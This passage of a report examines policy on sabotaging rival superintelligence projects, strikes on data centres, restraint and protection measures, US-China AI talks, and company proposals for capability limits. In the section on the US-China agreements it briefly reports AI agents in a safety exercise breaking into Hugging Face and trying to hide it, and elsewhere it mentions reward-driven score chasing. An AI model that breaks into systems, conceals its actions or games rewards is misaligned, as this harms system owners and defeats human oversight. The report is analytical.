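This reply depends on whether governments would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project even if nobody adopted MAIM. If they would, they would be safer explaining in advance what would provoke them, but otherwise a policy of threatening sabotage would add a danger. The reply is more convincing for cyberattacks, which states already use against each other, than for missile strikes, which Burdette and Demelash's work suggests they would probably avoid. The case for MAIM is therefore strongest for warnings and limited covert action against a few clearly dangerous methods, and much weaker for bombing data centres.

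### The CNAS study and China's reaction

In August 2026 a study by Jacob Stokes brought the idea of bombing data centres into the news. Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, works at CNAS, a prominent Washington think tank. He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when or whether it will arrive. He argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because its government would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence.

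None of the study's nine recommendations is for the United States to attack China. The closest is to run an exercise exploring when and how American officials might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI. Others are to open diplomatic channels with allies and China, track the inputs to AGI, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

The study also lists options for a country that had fallen behind. It could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltrating its facilities or by cyberattack. Stokes thinks a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). The last option is to attack with missiles and bombs, which Stokes describes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to escalation. He wants officials to work out in advance which sites they would attack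 and with which weapons, and to weigh the risk of a general war.

Some headlines presented this option as advice. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributed that instruction to Stokes, although the article quotes his warning about escalation. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), contains a similar error. The headline on Wilkins's article was more accurate, because Stokes did want the government to consider strikes.

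Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, gave this difference little weight. In a commentary, it called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and promised that China would not let the "fantasy" succeed. It stressed that Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later worked in the White House, and that some of the study's ideas might also enter government policy. It also quoted Stokes as wanting to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", and took this as an admission that he had sought political influence from the start. In the full remark, Stokes was comparing AI with nuclear weapons, because policymakers had to understand how those weapons worked before they could plan for them.

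The commentary suggests how discussing sabotage could provoke a rival even if no official has made a threat. A Chinese reader could conclude that Americans were preparing to attack, and that Chinese restraint would not keep the data centres safe. But a newspaper commentary is weak evidence of what China's leaders believe or how they would act. The two governments still announced a dialogue on AI that month, Axios reported.

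### Iran's attacks on data centres

By then, Iranian drones had already struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes came in March 2026, during the war that began with the American and Israeli attack on Iran. The Intercept (2026) reported that a target list labelled sites run by Microsoft, Google and other companies "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". American technology companies supply the Pentagon, so Iran could treat their buildings as part of the American war effort, as earlier attackers had treated arms factories.

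It is unclear whether the Amazon sites did any military work. TechRadar reported that the strikes knocked American military systems offline, but The Intercept found no confirmation that the attacks hindered US, Israeli or allied Gulf forces.

Iran was already at war and was hitting American interests within its reach. It was not trying to stop anyone from building AGI, and it did not demand that the United States halt an AI project. The damaged sites provided cloud services in the Gulf, so destroying them would have done little to slow AI research in the United States. The attacks resemble the wartime raids on nuclear sites more than Israel's sudden strike on Osirak.

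The Iranian strikes weaken one argument against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney thought governments would hesitate to bomb data centres because almost everyone regards such an attack as far beyond normal conduct. Iran has now done it and might find it easier to do again, particularly in a war. But Iran attacked buildings in two small neighbouring states. Most American and Chinese data centres are in their own countries, and the Modern War Institute expects this to protect them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

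## Restraint, reassurance and protection as alternatives to threats

A country that leads in AI can lower the risk of war without threatening anyone. It can try to show that it would not use its lead to destroy its rivals, which weakens their motive for a preventive attack. It can protect its data centres and power grid so that a first strike would gain less. It can also agree with its rivals on limits and warnings so that neither side mistakes an accident for an attack.

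### Promising not to use the advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They doubt such an advantage is possible, but think rivals might attack anyway out of fear of it. Their argument for restraint rests on self-interest. A preventive war would do the United States great harm even if it won, so it may gain by giving up an option it does not need. During the Cold War, it sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the peace stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

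A government can make a promise more believable by arranging to suffer a penalty if it breaks it, which political scientists call tying hands. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 200 by dominating its rivals but lose 50 in reputation and trade by breaking a public promise not to. It would break the promise, because only a penalty of at least 200 would stop it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Penalties that matter to a government today might be trivial to one that AI had made far richer and stronger. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

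Another method is to incur a sunk cost, which a government bears whatever it does later. Sunk costs, such as those of mobilizing an army, can demonstrate resolve but not restraint. If a preventive war would cost the United States 30, a restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 30 to avoid it. An aggressive government would accept up to 230, because avoiding the war would also let it go on to gain the 200. A rival therefore cannot infer restraint from a sunk cost, since an aggressive government would accept any cost that a restrained one would.

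A government could instead leave a deposit that it loses if it breaks its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. This penalty would not depend on voters, but it would have to be enormous, and an aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force.

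The strongest measures would remove the option to attack. American developers might build AI systems that cannot or will not design certain weapons, and the armed forces might rely on weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. A rival that was sure these measures were in place would not have to trust American intentions. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and a system that never designs a weapon could still do research that leads to one, or help to build a successor without the restriction. The weapons would have to recognize a real attack even though their owner might have reason to fake one, or an enemy to hide one. The rival would also need proof that the United States had no secret AI systems or unrestricted weapons.

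Patell and Guest also list steps the United States could take sooner. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, and narrow the exceptions that let presidents hide covert action from most of Congress. Each step is weak by itself, but several together might be enough. Some could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-designed weapons might convince a rival that those weapons were close.

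### Why an uncertain rival is easier to reassure

Even a sincere promise may not last, because governments change. A new president may be more aggressive than the last, or the same officials may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In their model, a rival that trusts the present government still attacks if the chance that the government turns aggressive is greater than

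cost of a preventive war to the rival / its loss from being trampled.

If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from being trampled, the United States has to persuade it that the chance of being trampled is no more than 20 per cent.

That calculation assumes the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose instead that it sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will gain it. The overall chance that the United States gains the advantage is then 30 per cent. Even if the rival thinks an American government with that power would be aggressive two times in three, the chance of facing one is only about 20 per cent (0.3 × 0.67), which is low enough for the rival to hold back. This is why Patell and Guest think modest measures may be enough. The promise also may not have to last for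 ever if the rival expects to catch up in a few years.

But this helpful uncertainty may disappear as AI improves. If the rival became 90 per cent sure of both points, it would tolerate only about a 25 per cent chance of aggression, down from 67 per cent. The United States would then need to give its most convincing assurances at a time when its growing power made them harder to believe.

### Making an attack less useful

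Protection does not require a rival to believe any promise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to help the country avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it, and draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

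Their RAND colleague Michael Mazarr proposes a related approach, Resilient Equilibrium, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. Under his proposal, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, although Mazarr accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. The United States would also watch foreign AI projects closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind.

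Mazarr emphasizes resilience most. Under his proposal, the United States would disperse, conceal and defend its AI facilities, and prepare the rest of the country to keep working through cyberattacks and other disasters. He argues that nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, and that MAIM reverses this logic by making the threat of a first strike permanent.

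Protection could help by reducing the first-strike advantage, which raises the threshold in the strike condition. In the earlier example of secret sabotage, the advantage was 10 and the threshold for striking was 33 per cent. If better protection cut the advantage to 2, the threshold would rise to about 71 per cent. Protection on either side has this effect, because a state loses less by waiting if its own data centres are well defended and gains less by going first if its rival's are.

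Protection can also discourage a preventive attack. In the earlier example of leaders who feared a rival's AI project, an attack that halved the danger saved them 10, while the risk of nuclear war added only 5. If the project were so well protected that an attack would reduce the danger by only a fifth, attacking would save them 4, which is less than the 5 added by the risk of war, so they would hold back.

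But protection also shields the project the rival fears, which is why MAIM's proponents want data centres to stay exposed. If cyberattacks no longer work, a government that still believes it faces subjugation may consider missiles.

Defending hospitals, power stations and military communications reduces the harm that a hostile superintelligence could do, without helping anyone build one faster. If both countries were confident of surviving in second place, they would have less reason to attack the leader. But some defences would alarm a rival. A system able to stop most nuclear missiles, for example, would bring its owner closer to the decisive advantage that other countries fear.

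Mazarr's advice to conceal facilities also conflicts with Patell and Guest's requirement for proof, since a rival cannot rule out secret data centres if the United States is hiding some. Stronger walls and better cybersecurity at known sites would partly avoid this conflict, because inspectors could still count the buildings.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

An AI system might cause a crisis that neither the American nor the Chinese government intended. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 AI agents using OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network, Chinese officials might think the American government had ordered it.

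The United States and China held their first AI dialogue that September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), although President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After Xi Jinping visited Washington the same month, both governments announced in writing that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold another round of the dialogue in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it. These commitments to talk do not limit what either country may build. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

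The incident channel addresses the fear behind pre-emption. Suppose an unexplained cyberattack raises one side's estimate of the chance that the other is about to strike from 10 to 40 per cent. A quick and convincing explanation could lower the estimate again. However, a government that had attacked on purpose would also say it was an accident, so the explanation would need evidence, which might reveal secrets.

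Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on cases of severe harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and Trump announced some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. The White House did not immediately respond to The Epoch Times's request for further comment.

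A rule that keeps humans in charge of military AI could reduce the danger from automated threats, because a person can still call off an attack that a program would carry out at once. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the US and Chinese governments have not explained how they would monitor compliance, and still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

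The talks did little to reduce the preventive motive. Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreements may be close to the most the two countries can manage at present, partly because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. That belief makes it harder to agree on limits, but it also gives China less reason to attack.

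### Limits proposed by the companies

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies limit how capable AI becomes. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower scores are better. On OpenAI's logarithmic version of the measure, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company has since got below 0.8. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed score until they could better understand and monitor AI.

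Eight days later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each in a series of limits. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other developers were following similar standards, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Shared limits would reduce that disadvantage for careful developers. But Pachocki did not say exactly what improvement in monitoring would allow developers to continue, or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

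Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. Such unsupervised self-improvement is also what MAIM's proponents most want to prevent. But he thought perplexity alone was a poor basis for a limit, because it measures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, which can make it much more capable without changing its perplexity. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

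| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity after the first stage (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure. He said a limit on the first stage would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He preferred to combine several safeguards, including tests of finished models, outside auditors based at the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to help build the next one.

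Checking such promises would be difficult even within one country. According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training start. It still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had mentioned a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. This is a small example of tying hands, but it depends on a court that can punish the company, and no court could punish the United States for lying to China about its AI projects.

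A limit on American companies alone might reassure China, but it would worry Americans who fear losing their lead. Trump had already asked American companies not to slow down, so that the country would stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

### Whether reassurance invites exploitation

A determined rival could treat American restraint as an opportunity. Patell and Guest quote Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". If that is right, a promise not to attack a rival's project lets the rival finish it. Friendly messages from the rival would prove little, because in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model the most aggressive governments send such messages to catch others unarmed.

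The choice between threats and reassurance depends partly on how likely the rival is to be aggressive rather than frightened. Suppose a threat of sabotage would cut the chance that an aggressive rival tries to dominate from 60 to 20 per cent, but raise the chance that a frightened rival attacks from 5 to 25 per cent. If both outcomes are equally bad, the threat reduces the overall danger only if the chance that the rival is aggressive is more than one in three. Nobody knows the real figures, and those who favour threats tend to have a different kind of rival in mind from those who favour reassurance.

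Some forms of restraint are easier to exploit than others. A United States that had given another country control of its chips, or locked its weapons until an enemy attacked, could be at a disadvantage if the other side cheated. Patell and Guest add that if the United States became able to bind itself, rivals might press it to make less reasonable promises too. By contrast, a government with no plans to conquer anyone gives up little by promising not to. Protection is even harder to exploit, because a data centre that can survive an attack can do so whatever the attacker's motive.

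Mazarr's proposal still relies on a threat to retaliate if someone attacks. A rival can comply fairly easily, since it can keep its AI industry and only has to refrain from attacking. Complying with MAIM is harder, because the rival must also give up its most promising route to superintelligence. But a threat to retaliate would not stop a rival from building superintelligence peacefully and using it for conquest later. Governments that think retaliation would still work at that point can accept Mazarr's approach, while those that expect superintelligence to defeat retaliation will still want a way to stop the rival's project.
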